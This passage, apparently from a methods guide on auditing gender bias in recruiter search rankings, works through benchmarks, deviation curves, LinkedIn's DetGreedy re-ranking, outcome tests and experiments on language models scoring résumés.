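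The auditor should choose the main rank and benchmark before collecting the data. Rank 25 is a sensible choice because the first page ends there. It is also the only one of the four ranks where women did worse than in the shuffled lists in the audit's job-title searches, so the auditor should test it again on a new set of searches.

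## Reading the shape and level of the curve

A benchmark is the same number at every rank, which limits what a change of benchmark can do to a deviation curve. If p₁ and p₂ are two benchmarks for the same list, and s(k) is women's share of the top k, then

[p₂ − s(k)] − [p₁ − s(k)] = p₂ − p₁

The share s(k) cancels out, so the two curves are the same distance apart at every rank.

Suppose the first 200 results for software developers include 30 women (15 per cent), and the first 25 include 2 (8 per cent). The deviation from the BLS figure of 20.3 per cent is 12.3 points at rank 25 and 5.3 at rank 200. The deviation from the list's own 15 per cent is 7.0 points at rank 25 and zero at rank 200. The two curves are 5.3 points apart at every rank from 25 to 200.

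The bends in a curve therefore come from the order of the candidates, and an error in the benchmark can't create or remove them. The height also depends on the benchmark, so a national percentage that is too low for New York lowers the whole curve. Women's skew also moves by a constant, ln(p₁/p₂), when the benchmark changes from p₁ to p₂. MinSkew doesn't, because a new benchmark can change which gender is worse off.

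### Splitting the gap into steps

The gap between a national statistic and the first page of results builds up in stages. The local workforce differs from the national one, LinkedIn's members differ from the local workforce, and the retrieved pool differs from the members. Written out, the deviation is

p(nation) − s(k) = [p(nation) − p(local)] + [p(local) − p(members)] + [p(members) − p(pool)] + [p(pool) − s(k)]

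Only the last bracket contains k, and only the last bracket concerns the ordering. Here is an example for civil engineers in New York, in which the national figure is the BLS's and the rest are invented:

| Step | Women's share (%) | Points at rank 25 | Points at rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation to local workforce | 21.8 to 24.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Local workforce to LinkedIn members | 24.0 to 19.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
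| Members to retrieved pool | 19.0 to 16.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pool to top k | 16.0 to 12.0 (rank 25) or 15.0 (rank 100) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Total deviation | | 9.8 | 6.8 |

The ordering accounts for 4.0 points of the 9.8-point gap at rank 25, or one woman on a page of 25. The other 5.8 points would remain, on average, if LinkedIn shuffled the list.

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) made the same split for political searches in *Quantifying Search Bias*. They scored the political leaning of tweets matching 25 queries on Twitter. The input bias was the average leaning of all the matching tweets, which is what a user would see if the order were random. They subtracted this from the bias of the ranked results, weighted towards the top, and called the difference ranking bias. For the most popular candidate of each party, the matching tweets leaned towards the other party. Twitter's ranking reduced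 this lean for the Democrat and increased it for the Republican, so ranking can offset bias from an earlier step or add to it.

Kulshrestha and colleagues also found that differently worded queries about the same debate could give very different biases. The wording of a recruiter's search matters in the same way, because it determines which members enter the pool. In 2022 LinkedIn introduced Diversity Nudges, which suggest extra filters when a search returns an unbalanced pool. Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, gives LinkedIn's example of a search for electrical engineers, where adding skills such as data analysis and Simulink would bring in more women. A LinkedIn vice president told Thier that women tend to list soft skills on their profiles while men lean towards technical ones. A recruiter who accepts the suggestion may see a smaller gap with the national figure even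 though the software ranks people as before. Behzad and colleagues never saw a nudge in their searches.

An outside auditor can usually measure the local workforce from census data and the pool from a narrow search. The share of women among LinkedIn's members is harder to get, but LinkedIn has at times sold similar figures. *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products* (2018), an article in the trade magazine Recruiter, reported that the company was adding gender figures for particular groups of workers to its Talent Insights reports. If those reports still include the figures, an auditor with a subscription could use them to estimate the share of women among members.

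Sometimes the split is impossible because nobody keeps the records. Staff at the Barcelona employment agency in *Applied and Filtered* search a commercial platform, and the agency does not record which profiles the platform leaves out. It therefore can't tell whether a group is missing from the results because of the search or because it was never in the database. The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over anywhere in the agency's data, which a study of how the platform orders candidates would not have revealed. People that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

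*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends asking at each stage where a disparity enters. At the ranking stage, this means checking whether candidates' positions differ after accounting for job-relevant evidence. The split can't show this, because the last bracket includes every reason for the order, good or bad.

### The audit's two sets of curves

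Behzad and colleagues plotted the job-title searches against both BLS percentages and the gender mix of the first 200 candidates. The gaps in the early ranks, such as the shortage of women among civil engineers and of men among interior designers, tended to narrow lower in the list. The gaps were larger when measured against the BLS figures than against the mix of the first 200 candidates.

For each query, the two curves are parallel because they differ by a constant, and they would be parallel even if the BLS figures were wrong. A better check on the findings would use different lists, such as those from the earlier round of the same searches. The sign of the deviation is also worth comparing, because it can change with the benchmark. In the software developer example, a share of 18 per cent at some rank would be 2.3 points below the BLS figure and 3 points above the list's own.

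The difference in size also comes partly from the choice of baseline. When a list is compared with its own overall share, the curve must reach zero at the last rank, so deviations in the later ranks are small. A curve based on BLS figures instead ends at the gap between the list's overall share and the BLS share. For the software developers, that gap is 5.3 points, and it does not depend on the order of the 200 people. The other 7.0 of the 12.3 points at rank 25 come from women being further down within those 200.

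If k includes missing (unlabelled) candidates, even a self-benchmarked curve doesn't end at zero. For example, if women are 30 per cent of labelled candidates and 10 per cent of the whole list is unlabelled, the women's curve ends at 3 points and the men's at 7. Behzad and colleagues found that some of their race curves didn't return to zero at rank 200, and attributed this to missing candidates.

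The race results show the audit's clearest gap in level. Compared with BLS figures, non-Hispanic White candidates were under-represented in nearly every job-title search, and the gap remained large deep into the list. When the first 200 candidates were the benchmark instead, no racial group was consistently under-represented. A curve that starts high and stays high suggests a mismatch between the benchmark and the pool. An obvious possible explanation is that New York has a smaller share of White residents than the country as a whole. The BLS percentage for White workers also includes White Hispanic workers, whom the audit's label excludes. Unless the auditors adjusted for this, their benchmark was too high even apart from the difference between New York and the country.

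For the narrower searches, the benchmark was the visible pool, so the curves should reflect only the ordering. Behzad and colleagues say that almost all the deviations are close to zero after about rank 75. But women's deviation at rank 100 still had a spread of 8.7 points, which is hard to see on the heat maps because their colour scale is so wide.

### How LinkedIn's re-ranking works

A list that LinkedIn has re-ranked by gender should have a curve of a particular shape. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in their paper on fairness-aware ranking at LinkedIn, describe several methods, of which the company deployed the simplest, called DetGreedy. The software sorts each gender by score and then fills the list from the top, with the gender mix of the retrieved pool as its target. At each rank k it does the following:

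1. It rounds k times each gender's target share down to get that gender's minimum in the top k, and up to get its maximum.
2. If one gender would fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring person of that gender who is still waiting.
3. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring person from any gender that is still below its maximum.

Suppose women are 20 per cent of the pool. The two best women score 0.91 and 0.70, and the nine best men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79.

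| Rank | Women required in the top k | Women allowed | Next man's score | Next woman's score | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | Man |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Man |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Woman |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Man |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 | Man |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Man |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | Woman |

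The first woman ranks 4th on her score. The second ranks 10th, ahead of a man with a higher score, because the top 10 must include two women.

The published algorithm compares women's scores with men's whenever neither gender is about to fall below its minimum, as at rank 4, so the scores can slightly favour one gender. If every man outscored every woman, women would get ranks 5, 10, 15 and so on. If every woman outscored every man, women would get ranks 1, 6, 11 and so on. Both lists have five women on the first page. Behzad and colleagues describe the method slightly differently, with each place going to the most under-represented gender, so that the software never compares a woman's score with a man's.

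Because each gender is always less than one person away from its target, women's deviation at rank k must be less than 1/k in either direction, which is 4 percentage points at rank 25 and 1 point at rank 100. Random orders often exceed this limit. In a list of 200 with 60 women, only about 36 per cent of shuffles would stay within it at rank 25. To stay within it at rank 100, the top 100 must contain exactly 30 women, which happens in about one shuffle in eight.

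### LinkedIn's figures and the audit's

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 by giving it to a random half of its Recruiter users, in an experiment with hundreds of thousands of people. The average MinSkew at rank 100 in this test, given earlier, was −0.259 for lists in order of score and −0.011 for re-ranked lists. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. Geyik and colleagues say the results were similar at ranks 25 and 50 but give no figures.

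An average of −0.011 is about as close to zero as DetGreedy can get. If women are around 30 per cent of the pool, rounding to whole people leaves one gender or the other about half a person short on average at rank 100, which gives a MinSkew of about −0.01. At rank 25, half a person is a larger fraction of the group, so the same calculation gives −0.05.

Behzad and colleagues tested whether the lists they collected could have an average MinSkew of −0.011. Using 328 observations from 72 queries and a statistical model that allows for repeated searches, they rejected that value at all four cutoffs, with p-values below 0.001. Their estimates follow, alongside rough values for lists with 30 per cent women that are either randomly shuffled, with 200 people each, or perfectly re-ranked.

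| Rank k | Audit | Shuffled lists | Perfect re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

The test shows that the visible lists were less even than LinkedIn's re-ranked lists from 2018. It doesn't show that the visible lists were biased, because shuffled lists would also fail it. With the audit's standard error of 0.030 at rank 25, a shuffled average of −0.20 is more than six standard errors below −0.011.

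The audit's values are still lower than those of the shuffled lists in the table, but the table understates how low the values of shuffled lists can be. Several of the audit's occupations have shares of women as low as 15 per cent, and with that share instead of 30 per cent, the shuffled average at rank 25 is −0.27. In a pool of 1,000, the shuffled average at rank 100 is −0.09. Missing candidates also lower the skew of both genders if they are included in k.

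The auditors' own shuffled lists have all these features. The auditors don't report MinSkew for these lists, but it can be estimated from the published averages and spreads for women and men, because the lower of two numbers is their average minus half the difference between them. The shuffled MinSkew is roughly between −0.25 and −0.31 at rank 25, and between −0.12 and −0.15 at rank 100. MinSkew for the actual rankings is lower than this by 0.05 to 0.11 at rank 25 and by 0.06 to 0.09 at rank 100, which means the worse-off gender had perhaps 5 to 10 per cent fewer places than a random order would have given it.

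That excess may be a real effect of the ordering, but it doesn't shrink much between rank 25 and rank 100, as it would if the problem were confined to the first page. Two other explanations would fit a steady excess. One is the benchmark for the job-title searches, which the auditors don't specify for this test. If they used BLS percentages, the difference in gender mix between the national workforce and the list would lower MinSkew at every rank. The other is missing candidates. The auditors say they kept only queries with more than 100 candidates and less than 15 per cent missing, but their published counts suggest this should leave about 60 queries, not 72. The extra queries may have had more hidden profiles than the limit allows.

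They also point out that women had the lowest skew at every cutoff in the 12 queries with almost nobody missing. This would be likely even with random ordering if women were the minority in most of those pools, because one missing person changes the smaller group's skew more.

LinkedIn's figure before re-ranking, −0.259, is far below −0.07 or −0.09, so in 2018 the scores seem to have separated women and men more than chance would, unless many of the searches had very few people of one gender. The audit's −0.213 at rank 100 is much closer to that figure than to LinkedIn's figure after re-ranking.

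### Do shrinking gaps indicate re-ranking?

Because the disparities shrink further down LinkedIn's lists, Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts the lists by gender. In the version published at AAAI, they write a little more cautiously that the results "suggest the use of demographic-aware post-processing".

A shrinking gap is poor evidence of how a ranker treats women. If the list includes everyone in the pool and the gap is measured against that pool, it ends at zero even when the ranker puts all the women last. In a pool of 200 with 60 women at the bottom, the gap would stay at 30 points until rank 140 and then fall to zero by rank 200. A random order also produces an early decline.

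The race gaps also tended to shrink, although LinkedIn's main papers on re-ranking don't report any adjustment for race. Behzad and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn may adjust for race too, or that the racial groups may simply have similar scores. Similar scores across genders would explain the shrinking gender gaps equally well.

The limit of 1/k is a much sharper test, and the audit's lists don't seem to meet it. In the job-title searches, women's deviations at rank 25 had a spread of 8.5 points, although re-ranking should keep each deviation below 4 points. At rank 100, the spread was 3.6 points and the limit is 1 point.

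Hidden profiles could make a perfectly re-ranked list look uneven. Labelling errors would have a similar effect, because LinkedIn's software uses genders inferred by LinkedIn, while the auditors used their own inferences.

Hidden profiles and disagreements over gender labels could make even perfectly re-ranked lists look uneven. If such lists had 200 people, 30 per cent of them women, with 15 per cent of the people hidden at random and the auditor's labels differing from LinkedIn's for 5 per cent of the rest, the spread in women's deviation would be about 6 points at rank 25 and 2.5 at rank 100. This would be true even if the number of hidden profiles varied from list to list and k included them. For shuffled lists, the figures are 8.6 and 3.2. The audit's figures of 8.5 and 3.6 are closer to those for shuffled lists, and most of its job-title searches had far fewer than 15 per cent of profiles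 hidden.

This is only moderate evidence against re-ranking in its 2019 form, because the spread of about 32 lists is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that hidden profiles are scattered at random. If the account holder's network included many more men than women, the hidden people would be disproportionately women, and the visible lists could be further from balance.

LinkedIn may also have changed its approach. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which the company describes exploring remedies that don't use demographic information, and using such information cautiously where justified. Nobody outside LinkedIn seems to know whether DetGreedy was still running in early 2025.

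The auditors' data could narrow this down. Five of the narrow searches had no hidden profiles. One was for business development managers, with 84 candidates, and four were for software engineers and engineering managers, with 111 to 166 candidates each. Together they contain 652 people, far fewer than the 5,700 the auditors labelled by hand. With careful labels for these people, anyone could check whether the number of women stays within one of its target at every rank. A few breaches might come from disagreements with LinkedIn's labels, but a shortfall of three or four women at rank 50 in list after list would be hard to reconcile with DetGreedy.

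### Jumps at page boundaries

The skew curves have noticeable dips and peaks around ranks 25, 50 and 75, where one page of results ends and the next begins. Behzad and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn may optimise its ranking at these cutoffs, and ask the company to publish documentation that would explain it.

Some of the jumps may be noise. If 5 of the first 25 candidates are women, one more woman at rank 26 raises women's skew by 0.14, while a man at rank 26 lowers it by 0.04. A single person can produce a visible step. With 12 curves on one chart, a few steps will fall near a page boundary by chance.

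There are also plausible mechanisms. Geyik and colleagues describe a system that ranks and re-ranks candidates in two rounds and delivers them page by page. If the software restarted its count on every page, rounding errors could accumulate. With a target of 30 per cent, each page of 25 should have 7.5 women, and the minimum is 7. Four pages at the minimum would have 28 women instead of 30, a deviation of 2 percentage points at rank 100. A continuous count would keep the deviation below 1 point. LinkedIn has not stated in its publications that it restarts the count.

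A cumulative curve is a poor tool for finding a page effect, because every point on it includes all the earlier ranks. The auditor should calculate the percentage of women at each position within a page, from 1 to 25, and average it over all pages and queries. These averages would show whether women were consistently scarce in the first few places of a page, and shuffling the labels would show how much variation to expect by chance.

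### Turnover from day to day

A curve describes one day's list, but a recruiter may run the same search all week. Behzad and colleagues define a group's churn rate as the percentage of its members who drop out of the top k between two days. In a model covering 48 queries over five days, men's churn rate was 7.1 percentage points lower than women's in the top 25 and 3.7 points lower in the top 50, with no clear difference in the top 75 or top 100. The auditors found no sign that group size explained the gap, and in randomly ordered lists women and men dropped out at nearly the same rate.

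The reported p-value of 0.001 for the top 25 probably overstates the evidence. The model compares the first day with each of the next four days, so all four comparisons for a query use the same first-day list. If the women on that list happened to be close to the cutoff, they would raise women's churn rate in all four comparisons. The model allows for differences between queries but not for a gender gap specific to one query. In the worst case, the true standard error would be about twice the reported 2.1 points, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

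Higher turnover can occur with any deviation, including zero. If one woman leaves the first page and another takes her place, women's share stays the same. The woman who leaves is visible for fewer days and may miss a message from a recruiter, while her replacement gains a chance of receiving one. A recruiter who searches every day might then see more women over the week, though a single search would not reveal the turnover.

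The auditors also couldn't tell why anyone left. A candidate may have found a job, updated a profile or slipped from rank 25 to rank 26. To tell these cases apart, an auditor could record how far each person moved and whether they were still in the list. If the women who left mostly reappeared just below the cutoff, they had probably been placed lower on the first page to begin with. The deviation curve for the first 25 ranks would then already include part of the same disparity.

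## Tests that can show whether a ranker treats women and men differently

A deviation curve shows how many women hold the top places, but not whether men with the same profiles would have ranked higher. Suppose 50 women and 50 men match a search, and 10 of the women and 30 of the men have a strong record for the job. The software fills the first 20 places by drawing at random from these 40 strong candidates. On average 5 women get a place, so women's share is 25 per cent, which is 25 points below their share of the pool, even though every strong candidate had the same chance.

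Suppose the strong candidates are 30 women and 10 men, and the software gives the first 20 places to 10 strong women and 10 strong men. The deviation is zero, even though all the strong men get a place and only a third of the strong women do.

Women and men in a real candidate pool can differ in experience, how much detail they put in their profiles and how readily they reply to recruiters. To find out whether a ranker treats them differently, an auditor can compare candidates with similar profiles, check the ranking against what later happened to the candidates, or change only the gender on a profile.

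### Comparing candidates with similar profiles

In 2018, Chen and colleagues published *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, a study of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, where employers search for résumés. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and recorded up to 1,000 candidates per search, about 850,000 in all. The sites have surely changed their rankings since, but the method works on any site that shows profiles.

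Chen and colleagues first tried to pair women and men with identical profiles, but this left less than 1 per cent of the candidates. They then used coarsened exact matching, which sorts each feature into bands and compares women and men in the same band on every feature. They divided experience into seven bands, such as five to eight years. Matched candidates also had to come from a search for the same job in the same city and be alike in education, how well their job title fitted the search and how recently they had updated their résumés.

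The table gives women's average rank minus men's, so a positive number means that women were further down.

| Site | Candidates | Gap before matching (places) | Gap after matching (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | Top 1,000 | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| Indeed | Top 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Monster | Top 1,000 | 25.4 | 5.4 |
| Monster | Top 100 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| CareerBuilder | Top 1,000 | 38.0 | 0.7 |
| CareerBuilder | Top 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

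The 38-place gap on CareerBuilder almost vanishes, but this could be because the lists differed in length, rather than because the men were better qualified. CareerBuilder returned fewer than 100 candidates per search on average, yet the average rank was above 200, so a few lists must have been very long. If women were more common in the long lists, they would have a worse average rank even if every list were in random order. Matching on job title and city removes this effect.

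In the top 100 on Indeed and Monster, matching widened the gap because differences between women's and men's profiles had offset part of it. On Monster, for example, women's job titles fitted the search slightly better than men's, which should have put the women higher.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the base-two logarithm of a candidate's rank from gender and the other features. They ran it in 12 versions, with and without matching. Men ranked higher in all 12, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The gender coefficients range from −0.012 to −0.071, so a man ranked between 1 and 5 per cent closer to the top than a woman with the same features. If she ranked 50th, he would rank between 47th and 50th. Other features had much larger effects. On Indeed, for example, the difference between the least and the most recently updated résumés changed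 a candidate's rank by a factor of about four.

Men have an advantage in the regression even in Indeed's top 1,000, where women rank higher on average. This is probably because the regression uses the logarithm of rank, which gives a difference of one place more weight near the top than lower down.

Sapiezynski and colleagues tested 412 résumé lists, which were all those with at least 100 people among the 692 that Chen and colleagues had collected from one of the sites. Without adjustment for the candidates' profiles, about 6 per cent of the lists seemed to disadvantage women and 3 per cent men, whatever pattern of attention the researchers assumed. They then assumed that recruiters read between a tenth and half of each list, and more lists under-represented women than men at every depth they tried. These results fit the regression quite well. A shift of 3 per cent is one or two places at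 rank 50, which is too small to see in a single list, and measuring it took hundreds of thousands of candidates.

Behzad and colleagues copied work histories and skills from LinkedIn in their second round, so a matched comparison is possible with their data. But one day's lists for the 40 job titles contain at most 8,000 people. If matching kept about 40 per cent of them, as it did on Indeed, the comparison could reliably detect only average gaps of about six places or more in a list of 200. A 3 per cent shift, which is three places at rank 100, would be too small to detect reliably.

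Matching also changes which candidates the result describes. On Indeed, the candidates kept by matching had less relevant job titles and skills than those it dropped, and they ranked lower. The matched figures therefore reflect ordinary candidates more than the strongest ones, whom recruiters see first.

### Does adjusting for experience remove bias or hide it?

Adjusting for a feature can hide a disparity in the same way that narrowing the benchmark too far can. If a ranker rewards unbroken experience, an auditor who adjusts for career breaks can fairly say that a man with the same break would have ranked as low as a woman, but people may object to the rule about breaks itself.

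Leaving out the adjustment also creates a problem, because the auditor would then hold the ranker responsible for every difference between women's and men's careers, including those that an employer has good reason to care about. For example, someone hiring a surgeon will want to know how many operations each candidate has done.

Some features are harder to defend than experience. On Monster, 65 per cent of the men and 61 per cent of the women said they would relocate. A ranker that rewarded this for a job that needs no move would put women lower for no good reason, and an auditor who adjusted for it would miss the problem. (Monster's rankings rewarded it only slightly, by about 1 per cent of a candidate's rank.)

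It seems best to report the gap first without adjustment, then adjusted for what the job clearly requires, and then adjusted for everything visible on the profile. If the gap disappears only at the last step, someone should have to justify the features that made it disappear.

A gap that remains after every adjustment could still come from something the auditor can't see, such as how quickly each person has answered recruiters in the past, so it doesn't prove that the ranker uses gender.

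### Checking the order against outcomes

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, proposed a test that auditors can run without seeing the candidates' profiles. It needs each candidate's rank, gender and outcome, such as whether a recruiter's message got a positive reply. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination, which led to a similar test for yes-or-no decisions such as loans.

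If the software ranks people by expected outcome, best first, regardless of gender, the person at rank 5 should do at least as well, on average, as the person at rank 6. This should still be true among only the lists with a man at rank 5 and a woman at rank 6. If the women at rank 6 in those lists do better on average than the men at rank 5, the order was unfavourable to women.

In symbols, let Y(a) be the outcome of the person at rank a. For any rank a that is above rank b, an unbiased ranker must satisfy

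average of [Y(a) − Y(b)] ≥ 0

for each combination of genders at the two ranks. The proof imagines swapping the two people. An unbiased ranker, as Roth and colleagues define it, gives each rank a weight w, which is larger near the top, and makes the expected total of weight times outcome as large as possible. A swap changes that total by

[w(a) − w(b)] × [Y(b) − Y(a)]

The first bracket is always positive, so swapping helps only when the lower-ranked person has the better outcome. If swapping would help on average in cases where a man is directly above a woman, the ranker can't have been sorting by expected outcome alone. The auditor only needs to check neighbouring ranks, because adding their inequalities together gives the inequalities for more distant ranks.

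The test needs a lot of data. Suppose 5 per cent of the men at rank 5 reply positively, compared with 6 per cent of the women just below them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the auditor would need about 6,400 lists with a man and a woman in those two places. Combining several ranks would reduce the number of lists needed.

The auditor must also correct for position bias, because the women at rank 6 may get fewer messages just because they are lower on the page. If moving up one place raises the outcome by 3 per cent, the women's 6 per cent becomes 6.2 per cent in the comparison. Without this correction the test is too lenient, since a high rank itself improves a candidate's outcome. The auditor should estimate the size of the correction from an experiment that shuffles the order.

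#### The InstaJobs result

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, software that LinkedIn used to decide which members to notify about a vacancy. The software scored members on how likely they were to apply and how likely a recruiter was to give the application any attention. InstaJobs did not display a ranked list, so position bias was not a concern. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the researchers made their own list by sorting up to 11 of the notified members by score, which gave ten pairs of neighbouring ranks to compare.

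When a man was directly above a woman, he had the better outcome on average, as the higher-ranked candidate should. But when a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten ranks, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. The order was therefore unfavourable to men. The researchers also had the scores, and confirmed that men had better outcomes than women with the same score. LinkedIn has since retired this version of the software.

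#### When the test misleads

A biased ranker can pass the test, so passing never shows that a ranker is unbiased. Suppose the software takes 1 point off every woman's expected reply rate, and neighbouring candidates typically differ by 3 points. Women ranked just below men would still have reply rates about 2 points lower than those men, so the test would not detect the penalty. Neighbours are closer together in long lists, so small penalties are easier to detect there. Roth and colleagues also prove that when outcomes and genders by rank satisfy all the inequalities, some unbiased ranker could have produced them.

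Re-ranking can make a list fail the test. In the earlier example of LinkedIn's re-ranking method, a woman with a score of 0.70 took tenth place ahead of a man with 0.79. If the scores were accurate, he would usually have the better outcome, and the test would correctly show that the order was unfavourable to men. The cause would be a deliberate policy of following the pool's gender mix.

Biased outcomes are the hardest problem. Suppose recruiters message 10 per cent of the men they see and 8 per cent of equally suitable women. A ranker that learns from those messages will place women lower, and the order will look correct because the women's recorded outcomes are lower too. Roth and colleagues point out that biased training data can make an algorithm behave as if it penalised one group. The test can detect this only if the auditor's outcomes are free of the same bias.

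The InstaJobs result has this weakness because recruiters' attention was part of the outcome. If recruiters favoured applications from men, that preference caused some of the men's better outcomes, and lower scores for men may have partly offset it.

An auditor could choose an outcome that depends less on recruiters' judgement, such as whether a candidate replies to a message or is still in the job a year later. But such outcomes exist only for people whom a recruiter chose to contact or an employer chose to hire, and these people may not be representative of the women and men in the list.

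### Changing only the gender signal

The most direct test is to change only the name or stated gender on a profile. Any consistent change in score or rank must then come from the gender signal. Sapiezynski and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues posted two résumés that differed only in gender, which appeared next to each other in the search results. This rules out a large penalty for being a woman, but not the small gap in the regression, which would also be only a place or two.

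LinkedIn's spam and identity checks prevented Behzad and colleagues from creating artificial profiles, but such profiles might have made a poor test anyway. A new profile has no history of answering recruiters, so the software has little basis for estimating how likely the person is to respond. The female and male versions of a profile might both have ranked too low to compare. Engineers inside the company could avoid this problem by copying real profiles, changing the names and pronouns, and scoring the copies without publishing them. They should compare the scores before re-ranking as well as the final ranks, because re-ranking deliberately uses gender.

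#### Language models that score résumés

Most of the recent experiments test language models, because anyone can submit thousands of résumés to one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), each of 13 models assessed 48,048 pairs of résumés, one from a man and one from a woman. The measure is the callback gap, the percentage of men who get a yes minus the percentage of women who do. With that many pairs, the standard error is below half a percentage point, so a gap of 1 point would be unlikely to arise by chance.

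*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, covers both the writing and the scoring of résumés. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass and colleagues (2024) had preregistered the plan to tell a model that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), which draws on the paper and on an announcement by Bocconi University, reports that six models produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation.

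Women and men received almost the same scores across all the occupations together, but Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian trade-press account of the study, reports gaps when the occupations are separated. Women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10 per cent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80 per cent.

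In a simulated first screening, a difference of only 2.7 per cent lowered women's chance of selection by 4.8 percentage points in the occupations with the fewest women. This is because a slightly lower score is enough to exclude someone close to the cut-off.

Gaps that favour women in some occupations and men in others can cancel out in an average across occupations. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He thinks this cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, and that auditors should check each occupation separately.

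The experiment also separates the effect of a candidate's stated gender from the effect of a résumé's wording. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. The wording mattered too. In women's résumés, the models put more emphasis on friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. A classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 per cent of the time after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, so hiding candidates' names solves only part of the problem.

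Instructions didn't help much. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent. Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the résumés more alike, but the bias in scoring remained.

The result can also depend on how the researchers signal gender. When they used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. A name may also suggest age, class or ethnic origin, so a test that relies on names should use many of them.

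#### Experiments that found a preference for women

Other experiments have found that models favour women. In Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), models compared the résumés of two candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes Rozado's result as a consistent preference for women in nearly all of the 22 models tested on 70 professions. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job adverts in male-dominated fields, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the task and the wording of the advert.

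The format of the task seems to matter too. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* discusses an experiment in which models preferred women when choosing between two candidates, but came closer to parity when rating résumés one at a time. However, in *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models rated women and non-White candidates slightly more suitable. They suspect this comes from the later stage of training, when developers try to correct biases.

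These disagreements make it risky to apply a result from one system to another. An auditor should test the actual model, in the format it uses and on the occupations for which it will rank candidates. If the model compares candidates side by side, the auditor should submit each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the choice.

None of these experiments tested LinkedIn's ranker. A ranker with the biases found in the PNAS study would produce a shortage of women in male-dominated occupations and of men in female-dominated ones. Behzad and colleagues found this pattern in several occupations when they compared their lists with BLS figures, but it could have other causes.

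### Comparing the ranker with human recruiters

A ranker that disadvantages women may still be an improvement on the recruiters whose work it takes over. Kaya and Bogers (2026) had the data to check this in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Since 2023, Jobindex's software has suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can look at the suggestions or skip them and search for themselves.

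Kaya and Bogers used the platform's own candidates as the benchmark. For each month, they divided the percentage of women with searchable CVs who made it onto a shortlist by the percentage for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The last column of the table converts their ratios into deviations, assuming that women were 47.7 per cent of the candidates, as they were among the CVs with a gender label.

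| Shortlist | Women's rate divided by men's | Approximate deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 suggestions from the software | 0.642 | 10.8 |
| The software's top k, with k equal to the number of people the recruiter contacted | 0.699 | 8.8 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 | 5.1 |
| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 | 3.9 |

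The software's lists were clearly less balanced than the recruiters'. The software was trained on candidates' replies to recruiters' messages, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that it picked up biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Women's share was higher in the software's top k than in its full list of 100 suggestions, so an auditor who used the full list as the benchmark would have concluded that the ranking favoured women.

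The most balanced shortlists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software work better together than separately. That conclusion is less certain because recruiters chose which suggestions to look at, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. Recruiters had no influence on the software's own lists, so those lists can help show whether the vacancies themselves differed. The software's top k had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions, which implies about 0.68 for the others. This difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters, so much of the apparent benefit could come from the kind of vacancy.

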